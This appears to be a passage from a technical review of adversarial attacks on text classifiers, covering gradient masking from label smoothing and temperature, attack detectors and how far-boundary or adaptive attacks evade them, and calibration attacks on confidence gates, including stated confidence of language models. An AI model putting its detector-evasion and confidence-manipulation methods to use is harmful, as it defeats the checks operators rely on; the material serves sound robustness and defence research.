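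| Dataset | Training temperature | TextFooler, temperature 1 | TextFooler, high temperature | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 200 | 18.79 | 26.83 | −1.01 |
| MRPC | 10 | 38.83 | 43.92 | +0.75 |
| CoLA | 10 | 5.43 | 9.17 | +0.51 |
| QNLI | 50 | 20.71 | 23.46 | −0.17 |
| Twitter emotions | 200 | 6.53 | 11.82 | −7.05 |

Choosing the best temperature from the same results used to measure these gains makes them look somewhat larger than a developer should expect. On MRPC, a temperature of 50 instead of 10 lowered accuracy under TextFooler to 31.88%, which is worse than ordinary training. On AG News, none of the high temperatures helped, and a temperature of 20 reduced accuracy under attack from 29.46% to 23.50%. But when the model trained on only 10,000 of the AG News articles, the same temperature raised accuracy under attack from 32.33% to 38.33%. The paper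 does not explain this reversal.

On Rotten Tomatoes, high-temperature training also made adversarially trained models more accurate under TextFooler. Accuracy rose from 17.73% to 24.55% for a model trained with PGD, which uses small harmful changes to the word representations, and from 22.36% to 26.92% for a model trained on texts altered by DeepWordBug. The second model's accuracy under DeepWordBug fell slightly, from 37.43% to 36.40%.

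According to Raina and colleagues, training at a high temperature pushes the logits further apart and so moves texts further from the decision boundary. This explanation is incomplete because a wider gap between logits helps only if the model's sensitivity to edits grows by a smaller factor than the gap does, and they did not measure sensitivity.

The training loss suggests how this might happen. For two labels and a logit gap of $g$, the strength with which one example pushes to widen its own gap is

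$$\frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{g/T}}.$$

At a temperature of 1, an example with a gap of 4 affects training only about 1/28 as much as one on the decision boundary. At 200, it affects training 99% as much. Training then keeps widening the gaps on texts the model already gets right, and the model may use more of the evidence in each text as a result. Nobody has tested whether this is why the model is harder to attack.

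### Smoothed image networks

Fu and colleagues carried out the most thorough audit of label smoothing, on CIFAR-10 images. Under a standard gradient attack, their networks appeared substantially robust once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.3 and most robust at $\alpha = 0.9$.

The network with $\alpha = 0.9$, which lost nearly all its accuracy under better attacks, shows two of the five signs of masking. A single large gradient step reduced its accuracy to 67.2%, while 20 smaller steps reduced it only to 74.8%. Images made by attacking another network, without access to the smoothed one, were more effective than either. In one attack, starting from a black image instead of the original photograph also cut the smoothed network's accuracy from 37.8% to 8.5%, but changed the accuracy of two adversarially trained networks by less than two points each.

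An audit that controls only the temperature can miss serious masking, and it would have missed this case. One of the attacks that Fu and colleagues tried follows only the sign of the gradient of a difference between two logits, and dividing the logits by a temperature does not change that sign. The smoothed network kept 74.1% accuracy under this attack.

Studies agree less about smoothing combined with random noise. Lee, Bae and Yoon (2021), in *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness*, conclude that the combination doesn't make image networks more robust. They base this on black-box attacks and a measure of the loss surface's curvature. Shafahi and colleagues had reported that a CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept over 73% accuracy under black-box attacks, compared with 64% for an adversarially trained one. For smoothing without noise, Goibert and Dohmatob reported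 gains against several standard attacks, but the network that Fu and colleagues audited also did well under a standard attack at first.

*Guidance Through Surrogate* cites evidence that moderate smoothing adds robustness in adversarial training, but too much reduces it. With ten classes and a smoothing level of $\alpha = 0.9$, the target probability for the correct label is only 0.19, close to the 0.10 of a random guess. The smoothed text classifiers had two labels and a target of 0.775 for the correct one, so the image results may overstate the problem for them.

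### Smoothed text classifiers

Nobody appears to have repeated Yang and colleagues' experiments with the temperature controlled, so the evidence on whether their gains are genuine is indirect, and it differs between attacks.

The gain against SemAttack is the most doubtful, because smoothing protected the models much more against this white-box attack than against the black-box ones. The related sign listed by Athalye and colleagues concerns which attack succeeds more often against the finished model, not how much the defense helps against each. TextFooler, a black-box attack, beat SemAttack on all four smoothed BERT models, but it had also beaten it on three of the four ordinary ones. The comparison is also loose, because the sign assumes that a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and these two attacks permit different substitutions.

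*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats high accuracy under white-box attacks and fair accuracy under black-box attacks as a sign of both partial masking and a real improvement. The AG News results fit this pattern, since smoothing lowered the success rates of all three attacks there.

SemAttack may also have become weaker simply because smoothing shrinks the logits. Its search follows the method of Carlini and Wagner, which minimizes the size of the change plus a constant $c$ times a term computed from the logits. Smaller logits make that term smaller, so if $c$ stays the same for both models, the attack on the smoothed one puts more weight on keeping the change small and less on causing an error. An auditor could check this by multiplying the smoothed model's logits by a constant, or by tuning $c$ for each model separately.

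The gains against TextFooler look more credible, at least with two labels. In that case, temperature has no influence on TextFooler in exact arithmetic. In practice, rounding can hide the effect of an edit when confidence is close to 1. Smoothing moves confidence away from 1, so if this affects the attack's search at all, it should make the search easier. The improvement of about seven points on SST-2 is therefore unlikely to come from the confidence level. Even an average confidence of 50.00007% added only three points on Rotten Tomatoes, and smoothed models are far more confident than that.

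This reassurance is weaker with four labels. Extreme under-confidence added more than 27 points on AG News, where smoothing also had its largest gain against TextFooler among BERT's main results, 11 points. Smoothed confidences are far from 25%, so they should disrupt the attack much less, but only a test at several temperatures could show how much of that gain remains.

### Why narrow and wide gaps are both said to help

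Label smoothing shrinks logit gaps and high-temperature training widens them, yet each reportedly makes text classifiers more robust. Once the logit gap for a review reaches 4, ordinary training barely widens it further, high-temperature training keeps widening it, and label smoothing with $\alpha = 0.45$ shrinks it towards 1.24.

Both reports could be right if smoothing shrinks sensitivity more than it shrinks the gap, while a high training temperature increases the gap more than it increases sensitivity, with each change measured as a factor. Adversarial training on images also shrinks sensitivity by a larger factor than the gap, and Shafahi and colleagues found that it made the gradients of the different logits slightly more aligned. An edit that lowers the correct logit then tends to lower its rivals too, which makes it harder to change the label. Neither of the text studies measured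 how far edits move the gap.

The two methods also helped on different datasets. On the MR film reviews, also called Rotten Tomatoes, smoothing barely protected BERT against TextFooler, while a training temperature of 100 raised its accuracy under attack from 21.01% to 27.12%. On the full AG News dataset, smoothing helped and high-temperature training hurt, although the high-temperature result comes from DeBERTa. If the size of the gap decided robustness, the same method should help on every dataset and the other should hurt. The different models and test conditions may explain part of the reversal, and the smoothing results still lack a temperature control.

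### A minimum evaluation

A claim that smoothing, or any other change in training, makes a text classifier harder to attack needs at least three tests. Each should compare the changed model with an ordinary one over several training runs.

The first audit controls for temperature. The auditor attacks both models at the same series of temperatures, from very low to very high, and counts a text as robust only if it survives at all of them. Both models must face the same number of attacks, because each extra attempt can only raise the success rate. The attack should use logits so that rounding can't hide the effect of an edit. Raina and colleagues recommend calibration as a minimum for every evaluation. Trying a range of temperatures also covers under-confident models.

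The second test uses transferred examples, which are texts that fooled one model and are then tried on another. A high success rate is strong evidence against a defence, as it was for smoothed image networks, but a low rate is only weak evidence that the defence works. When Raina and colleagues tested their DDi-AT model on TextFooler examples made to fool the ordinary classifier, its accuracy was 52.47%, far above the 18.36% after calibration. Word-level attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so their texts may be only just across the first model's decision boundary and still on the correct side of another's. The auditor should therefore also try the texts on a second ordinary model, trained from different random weights, to measure how often they transfer when there is no defence.

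The third test is an attack that uses only the classifier's predicted labels. It can start from a version of the text with so many substitutions that the classifier gets it wrong, then restore the original words one at a time as long as the label stays wrong. The classifier's confidence scores can't disrupt this search because the attack doesn't use them. For short texts, the auditor can also try every small edit. A 20-word review with 50 substitutes per word has 475,000 versions with exactly two words changed, and checking them all shows for certain whether any of them fools the classifier.

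If the advantage disappears under temperature control, it came from the model's confidence disrupting the attack. If it remains under temperature control but disappears under label-only attacks, the attack's search failed for some other reason, as it did on the smoothed image networks. An advantage that persists in all three tests is good evidence of real robustness to the substitutions the attacks permit.

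## Detection experiments: low confidence as a sign of word-level attacks

A classifier that attacks can fool is still usable if the operator can detect an attack in time to discard the altered text or pass it to a person. Confidence is the easiest signal to check because the classifier already returns it.

### Flagging texts with low confidence

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) made the highest softmax probability a standard baseline for finding misclassified inputs and inputs unlike the training data. An attack detector can use the same score by flagging every text whose confidence is below a threshold. This needs no extra training or computation.

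Flagging low-confidence predictions should work against TextFooler, because it stops as soon as the label changes, and at that point the wrong label usually leads by only a little. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021) gives a typical example. A small network labeled a news item about a browser flaw "science and technology" with 99.0% confidence. After TextFooler changed "flaws" to "mistakes", "features" to "hallmarks" and several other words, the network labeled it "world news" with 54.2% confidence.

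In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how well plain confidence detects such texts. They attacked BERT on four tasks and set the threshold so that the detector flagged 10% of clean texts. It then caught 95.2% of TextFooler's successful attacks on AG News, 73.9% on Yelp, 64.0% on SST-2 and 56.7% on SNLI. The AUROC ranged from 0.84 on SNLI to 0.98 on AG News.

### Attacks that continue past the boundary

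Yin and colleagues also found that the gap between the classifier's two highest probabilities was small in the attacked texts that the more elaborate detectors caught and large in those they missed. The detectors had apparently learned to recognise closeness to the decision boundary. Attacked texts are close to the boundary because the attack stops soon after crossing it, and an attacker can avoid this by continuing to change words.

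A far-boundary adversarial example $x^*$ has to meet one condition more than an ordinary one:

$$f(x^*) \neq f(x) \quad\text{and}\quad p\bigl(f(x^*)\mid x^*\bigr) \ge \epsilon.$$

Here $f$ gives the predicted label and $\epsilon$ is the minimum confidence that the wrong label must reach. The usual constraints on meaning and grammar still apply. Yin and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.7 on SNLI and 0.9 on the other tasks, so that attacked and clean texts had about the same average confidence. A filter that rejects predictions with confidence below 0.90 would therefore accept every far-boundary text from SST-2, Yelp and AG News.

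The longer search did little further damage to the texts. Human raters scored how well the altered texts kept their meaning on a scale from 1 to 5. On SST-2, ordinary attacks scored 3.96 and far-boundary attacks scored 3.90. On Yelp, the scores were 4.11 and 4.08. Software also found only slightly more grammatical errors. These comparisons include only attacks that reached the required confidence, so they don't show how many attempts fell short.

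### How ADDMU measures uncertainty

A confident prediction can still be unstable. ADDMU (adversary detection with data and model uncertainty) runs the classifier many times with small random changes and measures how much its prediction varies.

To measure model uncertainty, ADDMU runs the same text through the network ten times, each time switching off a random 20% of the network's internal units. It then computes the variance of each label's ten probabilities and averages the variances over the labels.

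ADDMU measures data uncertainty by varying the text while keeping the network fixed. It makes 100 copies of the text with random words blanked out, 25 at each of four rates from 10% to 40%. For each copy, it computes 1 minus the probability of the label predicted for the full text, then averages the 100 values. On SNLI it uses only 25 copies, all at the 10% rate.

The two measures have different scales, so ADDMU converts each into a p-value, the share of clean texts with an uncertainty at least as high. If 5% of clean texts match or exceed a text's model uncertainty and 2% match or exceed its data uncertainty, ADDMU multiplies 0.05 by 0.02 to get 0.001. It flags the texts with the smallest products. If the measures were independent, Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, would turn the product of 0.001 into a combined p-value of about 0.008. They probably aren't, since an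 ambiguous text can raise both, but detection requires only the ranking of the products.

The table shows the share of TextFooler's successful texts that each detector caught while flagging 10% of clean texts, with the AUROC in parentheses.

| Task | Confidence, ordinary attack | Confidence, far-boundary | ADDMU, ordinary attack | ADDMU, far-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 64.0% (0.880) | 31.2% (0.819) | 67.1% (0.888) | 62.0% (0.880) |
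| AG News | 95.2% (0.975) | 82.0% (0.915) | 99.2% (0.986) | 97.5% (0.978) |
| Yelp | 73.9% (0.906) | 66.0% (0.871) | 78.7% (0.916) | 72.8% (0.897) |
| SNLI | 56.7% (0.836) | 26.8% (0.751) | 68.9% (0.897) | 53.6% (0.875) |

Against ordinary attacks, ADDMU raised the AUROC by only about 0.01 on three of the four tasks, and it required 110 extra runs of the classifier for each text. It helped much more against far-boundary attacks on SST-2 and SNLI, where it detected about twice as many attacked texts as confidence alone.

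Detection rates varied more across other attacks. With BAE on Yelp, plain confidence caught 68.3% of ordinary attacks and 69.1% of far-boundary ones, so the longer search did not help the attacker. On SNLI, it caught 10.2% of far-boundary attacks that misspell words, about as many as flagging 10% of texts at random would catch.

Yin and colleagues write that earlier detectors do worse than random guessing on far-boundary examples. This is true only of the F1 score, and only if guessing means flagging half of all texts, which gives an F1 of 50%. Flagging a random 10% of texts would give about 17%. Against far-boundary TextFooler attacks on SST-2, detection by confidence alone reached an F1 of 44% and an AUROC of 0.82.

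That AUROC looks surprisingly high for two groups of texts with about the same average confidence. This is probably because most clean texts score very close to 1 and a few uncertain ones lower the average, while the attacked texts score just above 0.9 because the search again stopped as soon as it reached that threshold. If so, an attacker who aimed for 0.99 would be harder to detect.

Some of the missed attacks had changed the sentiment of the text itself. Yin and colleagues asked people to relabel altered texts from SST-2 and Yelp. For BAE attacks on SST-2, people judged that the sentiment had changed in 59.7% of the texts ADDMU missed, compared with 13.6% of those it caught. In one missed text, BAE had replaced "bright" with "bad" in a sentence about a film's sheen, so the classifier's new label was correct and there was no error to detect.

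The comparison also favors ADDMU somewhat, because its developers tuned its settings on attacked validation texts, while plain confidence has only a threshold to tune.

### Detectors that use other signals

Word substitutions have to work together to change a label, so further random changes can undo their effect. Wang and colleagues first tested this by blanking out 40% of the words in attacked AG News texts. The classifier then labeled about half of these texts correctly again, while its accuracy on clean texts treated the same way stayed above 90%.

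The RS&V detector replaces words with synonyms instead of blanking them out, because this preserves more of the meaning. It makes 25 copies of a text and replaces 60% of the words in each at random (80% for long film reviews), leaving very common words unchanged. It then adds up the logits from all the copies and flags the text if the label with the highest total differs from the label predicted for the original. It also returns the label with the highest total as a correction. With BERT on AG News, this raised accuracy under TextFooler attacks from 61.3% to 92.5% and lowered clean accuracy only from 94.9% to 94.6%.

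*Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) presents MLMD, a detector that blanks out one word at a time and uses the language model RoBERTa to propose three replacements. It then computes the share of the resulting texts that the classifier gives the same label as the original. This share is usually close to 1 for clean texts and lower for attacked texts. Because the classifier runs once for each replacement, a 20-word review requires 60 runs and a 215-word review requires 645.

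MLMD also benefits from attacks that stop early. Zhang and colleagues found TextFooler's texts relatively easy to detect, which they attribute to the texts being close to the decision boundary, where replacing one word is often enough to restore the label. They didn't test attacks that push texts further past the boundary. Most of the signal comes from the blanking, since leaving out the language model's replacements lowered accuracy by only about 1 to 5 points.

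Other detectors examine the classifier's internal features, the list of numbers (768 in BERT) from which it computes the logits. The features of texts with the same label tend to form a cluster, and those of an attacked text may fall outside the cluster of its new label.

*Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) introduced Robust Density Estimation (RDE), which fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each label's training texts. A direct fit is unreliable because the features have many dimensions and some texts are outliers, so RDE compresses the features to 100 dimensions and fits the distribution to the most compact subset of the texts. It flags inputs that are improbable under the distribution of their predicted label.

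*Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) introduces LAROUSSE, which drops the assumption of a bell shape. LAROUSSE randomly cuts the feature space in two 10,000 times and counts how many of a small sample of training texts with the predicted label fall on the same side as the input. The count is usually higher for a text in the middle of the cluster than for one at the edge. The text's score is the average over all the cuts, and LAROUSSE flags texts with low scores.

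| Detector | Datasets | Main result | Did the attacker know of the detector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS&V | AG News, IMDB, Yahoo! Answers | F1 of 96.2%, 97.2% and 94.1% (BERT, TextFooler) | Tested on AG News with one small network |
| MLMD | AG News, IMDB, SST-2 | Accuracy of 98.3%, 94.6% and 90.1% (BERT, TextFooler) | Not tested |
| RDE | IMDB, AG News, SST-2, Yelp | AUROC of 0.977, 0.969 and 0.877 on the first three (BERT, TextFooler) | Tested on IMDB |
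| LAROUSSE | SST-2, AG News, IMDB | Average AUROC of 0.920 (BERT) and 0.934 (RoBERTa) over nine attacks | Not tested |

These figures use different measures and different mixtures of texts, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. The main comparisons in the four papers also leave out plain confidence, which is a stronger baseline than the ones they include. When Yin and colleagues compared RDE with plain confidence on ordinary TextFooler attacks, confidence had the higher AUROC on all four tasks, by 0.005 to 0.026.

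The scores are now mostly of historical interest, because the papers date from 2021 to 2023 and their classifiers were BERT, its relatives and older networks. For a decision model, the choice of detector depends first on what the service reveals. A customer who sees only probabilities can use plain confidence, RS&V, MLMD or the data half of ADDMU, paying for every extra query. RDE, LAROUSSE and the model half of ADDMU require access to the network. All these experiments altered only words or characters, so they did not test whether confidence gates stop instructions inserted into a decision model's input.

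### Attackers who know about the detector

Far-boundary attacks aim for high confidence in the wrong label, so ADDMU's good results against them do not show how well it would detect attacks that also try to lower the two uncertainties it measures. Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that, for image classifiers, attackers with partial knowledge of a detector could bypass ten detection methods.

Yoo and colleagues tested an attacker who knows that RDE uses internal features but has no access to the parameters. The attacker keeps altering the text after the predicted label changes, to move it deeper into the cluster of the wrong label. On IMDB, RDE's AUROC against TextFooler fell from 0.977 to 0.947 with BERT and from 0.986 to 0.929 with RoBERTa. The attack on RoBERTa needed 786 queries per text instead of 625.

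Detection worsened more in the tests by Yin and colleagues. On Yelp, far-boundary attacks reduced the share of TextFooler texts that RDE caught from 72.0% to 31.5%, although the AUROC fell only from 0.896 to 0.827. Detection at the threshold an operator would use can therefore drop sharply even when the AUROC drops little.

Defenders can respond by retraining the classifier. Yoo and colleagues briefly trained it to be uncertain about 80 attacked texts that the detector had already caught. This raised RDE's AUROC against the stronger attack to 0.956 with BERT and 0.945 with RoBERTa. An attacker with full access can still evade RDE by optimizing its score directly. In their tests, attacks strong enough to approximate this made the texts less grammatical and less similar to the originals, so a person or a language model might notice them. The far-boundary texts with a confidence of 0.9 showed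 almost no such damage, which suggests that the damage increases sharply only under much stronger attacks.

To test RS&V, Wang and colleagues let the attacker query the classifier and the detector together. On AG News, accuracy stayed between 81% and 89% under five attacks, roughly the same as when the attacker did not know about the detector. With a competing detector that replaces rare words with common ones, accuracy fell from 76–80% to 43–51%, probably because the attacker could avoid rare words.

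Wang and colleagues suggest that RS&V held up because its randomness makes good substitutions hard to find. Extreme confidence can make a model appear robust in the same way, by disrupting the attacker's search. An attacker who sent each candidate text several times and averaged the results would get a steadier signal, making this a harder test of RS&V.

Colombo and colleagues argue that LAROUSSE resists gradient-based attacks because its score has no usable gradient. The lack of a gradient offers little protection against black-box attacks such as TextFooler, and Athalye and colleagues broke image defences that relied on masked gradients.

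### Label smoothing and the ranking of answers

Label smoothing lowers a text classifier's confidence in its wrong answers. This helps a detector that flags the least confident texts only if confidence in right answers falls less, because its results depend on how the texts rank by confidence. The average confidences published by Yang and colleagues aren't enough to tell whether label smoothing helps, because a detector's AUROC depends on how the confidences of clean and attacked texts overlap.

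Evidence from images suggests that label smoothing makes confidence worse at ranking answers by how likely they are to be correct. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, studied selective classification, the task that a confidence gate performs. Smoothing sometimes improved accuracy over all images, but smoothed networks made more mistakes among their most confident answers, and more smoothing made this worse. On ImageNet, an operator who tolerated 1% errors among accepted answers could accept almost none from the smoothed networks.

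In one experiment, Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same objects, which the networks had not seen in training. They accepted the most confident 10% of the answers (9,088).

| Training | Errors among accepted answers | Error rate | Error rate on accepted sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | 168 | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.1 | 470 | 5.2% | 17.8% |
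| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 774 | 8.5% | 24.1% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 905 | 10.0% | 27.4% |

The explanation starts from the difference that smoothing makes to the gradient of the loss. For the highest logit, $z_{\max}$, this difference is

$$\frac{\partial(\mathcal{L}_{\text{smoothed}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}})}{\partial z_{\max}} = \alpha\left(1 - P_{\text{error}} - \frac{1}{K}\right),$$

where $P_{\text{error}}$ is the true probability that the prediction is wrong. Training moves against the gradient, so a positive value pushes the highest logit down. With two labels and $\alpha = 0.45$, the push is 0.20 for a prediction with a 5% chance of error and only 0.045 for one with a 40% chance. Smoothing therefore holds down the confidence of good predictions more than that of doubtful ones.

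Smoothing would not change how a perfectly fitted network ranks its answers by confidence, because its smoothed probabilities would still rise with the true ones. It does harm where the network fits badly and is about equally confident in two answers, although one is much more likely to be wrong. Smoothing then lowers the network's confidence in the better answer further.

Like the sketches, attacked texts have few similar examples in ordinary training data. If the same mechanism applies to them, smoothing would make confident attacks harder to detect, even where it makes attacks succeed less often. This is only a prediction, because Xia and colleagues did not attack their networks and used images for their main experiments. Researchers could test it directly by attacking a smoothed and an ordinary text classifier and comparing the AUROC of plain confidence for ordinary and far-boundary examples.

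The remedy for images is logit normalisation, which needs no retraining. It subtracts the mean from the logits and replaces confidence with

$$u = \frac{\max_k z_k}{\bigl(\sum_k |z_k|^p\bigr)^{1/p}},$$

with $p$ chosen on validation data. In the smoothed networks, wrong answers tended to have a higher top logit than right answers with the same confidence. Normalisation lowers the score when the top logit is higher, so it moves these wrong answers down the ranking. Xia and colleagues found that it recovered most of what smoothing had cost. It did little for networks trained with hard targets, where the top logit contains no such extra information.

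This remedy cannot help a two-label classifier. After subtracting the mean, a logit gap of $g$ leaves logits of $g/2$ and $-g/2$, and the formula gives $2^{-1/p}$ for every text. With two labels, the gap alone determines the confidence, and the formula cancels it. Sentiment classifiers, which account for much of the evidence on smoothing and text attacks, would need a different correction.

### Few attacks, many alarms

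Yin et al. and Zhang et al. tested their detectors on equal numbers of clean and attacked texts. In a working system, attacks may be rare, and a larger share of alarms would then be false. Suppose a detector catches half of all attacks and flags 5% of clean messages. If 100 of 10,000 messages are attacks, it raises 50 genuine alarms and 495 false ones, so only 9% of its alarms are genuine. If half of the 10,000 messages are attacks, it raises 2,500 genuine alarms and 250 false ones, so 91% are genuine.

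If a review costs 1 and an error costs 10, the 545 reviews cost 545 and prevent errors that would have cost 500, so the detector costs slightly more than it saves. It would break even if the reviewer also corrected about five ordinary mistakes among the 495 clean messages. That is quite likely when the detector uses plain confidence, since a classifier makes more mistakes where its confidence is low.

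If 100 of 10,000 messages are attacks, a detector that catches half of them can flag only about 0.5% of the clean messages before most of its alarms are false. The detection rates for ADDMU and plain confidence were measured with 10% of clean texts flagged. LAROUSSE has an AUROC of 0.934, but to catch 90% of attacks on RoBERTa it has to flag 29% of clean texts on average. On the same 10,000 messages, it would raise about 2,960 alarms, of which 90 would be real. An attacker could add to the false alarms by lowering the classifier's confidence on messages that it still labels correctly.

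## Stress tests: attacks aimed at the confidence score

An attacker can do damage by changing only a classifier's confidence score. Suppose software acts on answers with confidence above 0.90 and sends the rest to a reviewer. If an attacker raises the confidence of a wrong answer from 0.70 to 0.95, the software acts on an error that the reviewer would have caught. If the attacker lowers the confidence of right answers from 0.97 to 0.80, they all go to the reviewer. The labels stay the same in both cases, so counting flipped labels would not reveal either attack.

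Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested attacks on the confidence scores of image classifiers. They warn that a large number of doubtful cases could slow down the experts who review them, and that a self-driving car could miss a stop sign if its classifier misread the sign with high confidence.

### Four ways to distort confidence

An under-confidence attack narrows the gap in probability between the predicted label and the next most likely one. An over-confidence attack pushes the probability of the predicted label towards 1. Both reject any change that would alter the label. A random confidence attack picks a target between $1/K$ and 1 for each input and moves the confidence towards it, which makes the scores plausible but largely uninformative.

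The maximum miscalibration attack raises confidence on wrong answers and lowers it on right ones, so the attacker has to know which answers are right. If the attack succeeds completely on a classifier with accuracy $q$, wrong answers have a confidence of 1 and right answers have $1/K$, which gives

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\max} = (1-q)\cdot 1 + q\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right) = 1-\frac{q}{K}.$$

At 90% accuracy, the maximum is 0.55 with two labels and 0.991 with 100. The lower maximum for two labels doesn't help an operator much, because almost any gate would reject a prediction with a confidence of 0.5.

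### Results on images

Obadinma and colleagues attacked two common kinds of network, ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer (ViT), using 500 test images each from CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (everyday objects) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). For each image, a black-box search tried up to 1,000 small changes and kept those that moved the confidence in the intended direction. The table gives the ECE in percent.

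| Network and data | Before attack | Under-confidence | Over-confidence | Maximum miscalibration | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 5.2 | 54.0 | 12.4 | 60.6 | 55.8 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 3.5 | 36.1 | 2.8 | 39.7 | 34.4 |
| ResNet-50, GTSRB | 1.9 | 39.6 | 2.9 | 41.9 | 39.9 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 6.4 | 57.2 | 4.3 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 13.7 | 42.6 | 8.1 | 41.5 | 36.4 |
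| ViT, GTSRB | 4.0 | 45.9 | 2.9 | 51.9 | 45.4 |

The over-confidence attack lowered the ECE in four of the six cases, but it can still do harm. If a classifier is right 97% of the time and its confidence is near 1 on every answer, its ECE is only about 3%, yet every error passes the gate. On CIFAR-100, the attack raised the ResNet's average confidence to 99.6%, so at most about 4% of its answers could have had confidence below 0.90. The network was wrong on 11.9% of the images, so most of its errors must have had confidence of at least 0.90.

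Whether an attack does more damage by raising or lowering confidence depends on the classifier's accuracy. At the earlier costs of 10 for an error and 1 for a review, accepting all of the ResNet's answers on CIFAR-100 costs 119 per 100 images, compared with 100 for reviewing them all. On Caltech-101, where the ResNet is 96.6% accurate, accepting everything costs 34, so an attacker who can alter every input would do more damage by lowering confidence.

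Lowering confidence is also easier than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images on which the ResNet was about 90% confident, with a target change of 10 points, the search took an average of 8.5 queries to lower confidence and 36.5 to raise it. For the ViT, the averages were 20 and 884. The softmax explains part of this difference. With two labels, lowering confidence from 0.90 to 0.80 means reducing the logit gap from 2.20 to 1.39, while raising it to 0.99 means increasing the gap to 4.60, a change about three times as large.

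White-box versions of the attacks were often weaker than the black-box versions. The white-box under-confidence attack raised the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 to only 21.3%, while the black-box search raised it to 54.0%. Obadinma and colleagues attribute this to the rule against changing the label, which excluded the most powerful gradient steps. A real white-box attacker could also use the black-box search, so the white-box figures understate the threat.

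Detectors built for label-changing attacks also did poorly against attacks on confidence. One that analyses frequency patterns in the network's features had an AUROC of 1.00 against an ordinary black-box attack on CIFAR-100, but only 0.71 against the under-confidence attack and 0.52 against the over-confidence attack. Flagging low-confidence predictions doesn't help either, because it misses the over-confidence attack and raises the alarms that an under-confidence attacker wants.

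Averaging the two networks' predictions gave only partial protection. When Obadinma and colleagues tested this combined model on white-box under-confidence images made for the ViT, its average confidence fell from 92.0% to 63.7%, while its ECE rose only from 2.8% to 4.8%. With an ECE that low, accuracy must have fallen below 69%, so the images evidently changed many of the combined model's predicted labels, although they did not change the ViT's.

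### Why recalibration on clean data cannot repair this

Suppose a classifier returns a confidence of 0.90 for 100 ordinary messages and labels 90 of them correctly. Attackers then send 20 messages that it labels wrongly and raise the confidence on each to 0.90. Accuracy at this score drops to 90 out of 120, or 0.75.

Temperature scaling and similar methods use a fixed rule to correct each confidence score. (With more than two labels, temperature scaling also uses the other logits, but an attacker can imitate those too.) The rule has to return the same number for all 120 messages. If an engineer fitted it on ordinary messages, it returns 0.90 even for the attacked messages, where none of the answers are right. If the engineer refits it on the mixture, it returns 0.75, which is 15 points too low for the ordinary messages and 75 points too high for the attacked ones. The refitted rule also becomes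 wrong on average as soon as the share of attacked messages changes.

A better correction needs information besides the score, and that information helps only if the attacker can't manipulate it too. Multi-domain temperature scaling, for example, uses the network's internal features to choose a separate temperature for each image. Obadinma and colleagues fitted it on clean images and on images from both the under-confidence and over-confidence attacks. Under the maximum miscalibration attack, the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 was still 61.7%, about the same as without correction.

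The table compares other defences for the ResNet, in percent. The last three columns give the ECE under the maximum miscalibration attack.

| Defence | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | ECE before attack, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1 | 5.2 | 60.6 | 39.7 | 41.9 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0 | 3.4 | 64.3 | 34.7 | 39.6 |
| Spline recalibration | 87.6 | 2.0 | 68.1 | 10.4 | 12.9 |
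| Ordinary adversarial training | 79.0 | 3.5 | 43.1 | 7.9 | 16.0 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2 | 4.8 | 50.4 | 26.4 | 32.4 |
| Misleading the attacker's search | 88.0 | 3.8 | 22.5 | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0 | 5.1 | 21.8 | 6.5 | 9.7 |

Spline recalibration, which fits a flexible curve to the scores, did much better on two datasets than on the third. Training on calibration attacks helped less than ordinary adversarial training. Three of the most robust published CIFAR-100 networks already had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 14% to 19% before the attack, and 21% to 25% under it. They were also only 62% to 69% accurate.

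One of the two best defences slightly alters the logits so that a search guided by scores goes in the wrong direction. An attacker who has the network's parameters or prepares the images on a similar network might get around it.

Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed, moves all confidences into a narrow range near the top of the scale. It relies on the classifier being accurate, so that high confidence is usually justified. But it can lower the ECE without fixing a confidence gate. Suppose a two-label classifier gets 96 of 100 answers right, and an attack moves the right answers to 0.50 and the wrong ones to 1. The ECE is 0.52. Compressing the scale from 0–1 to 0.8–1 moves the right answers to 0.90 and leaves the wrong ones at 1, which cuts the ECE to 0.136. A gate at 0.95 would still accept the four wrong answers and send the 96 right ones to a person.

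Real attacks rarely raise the confidence of wrong answers enough to move them far up the confidence ranking. Obadinma and colleagues expect these answers to stay near the bottom because raising confidence takes so many queries. However, they measured calibration error, not how many errors a confidence gate would accept.

### From images to text

These experiments all targeted image classifiers, but word-level attacks could work the same way. Hu and colleagues describe an under-confidence attack on decision models, and stopping TextFooler just before the label changes would have a similar effect. Word substitutions change confidence in larger steps than pixel changes do, so such an attack may not get as close to the decision boundary.

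In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu attacked the confidence that language models state in words, such as "B, 80%". The main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 on medical exam questions, questions about common misconceptions, and true-or-false questions that require several steps of reasoning. The attacks searched for changes to the question, using the stated confidence as a guide.

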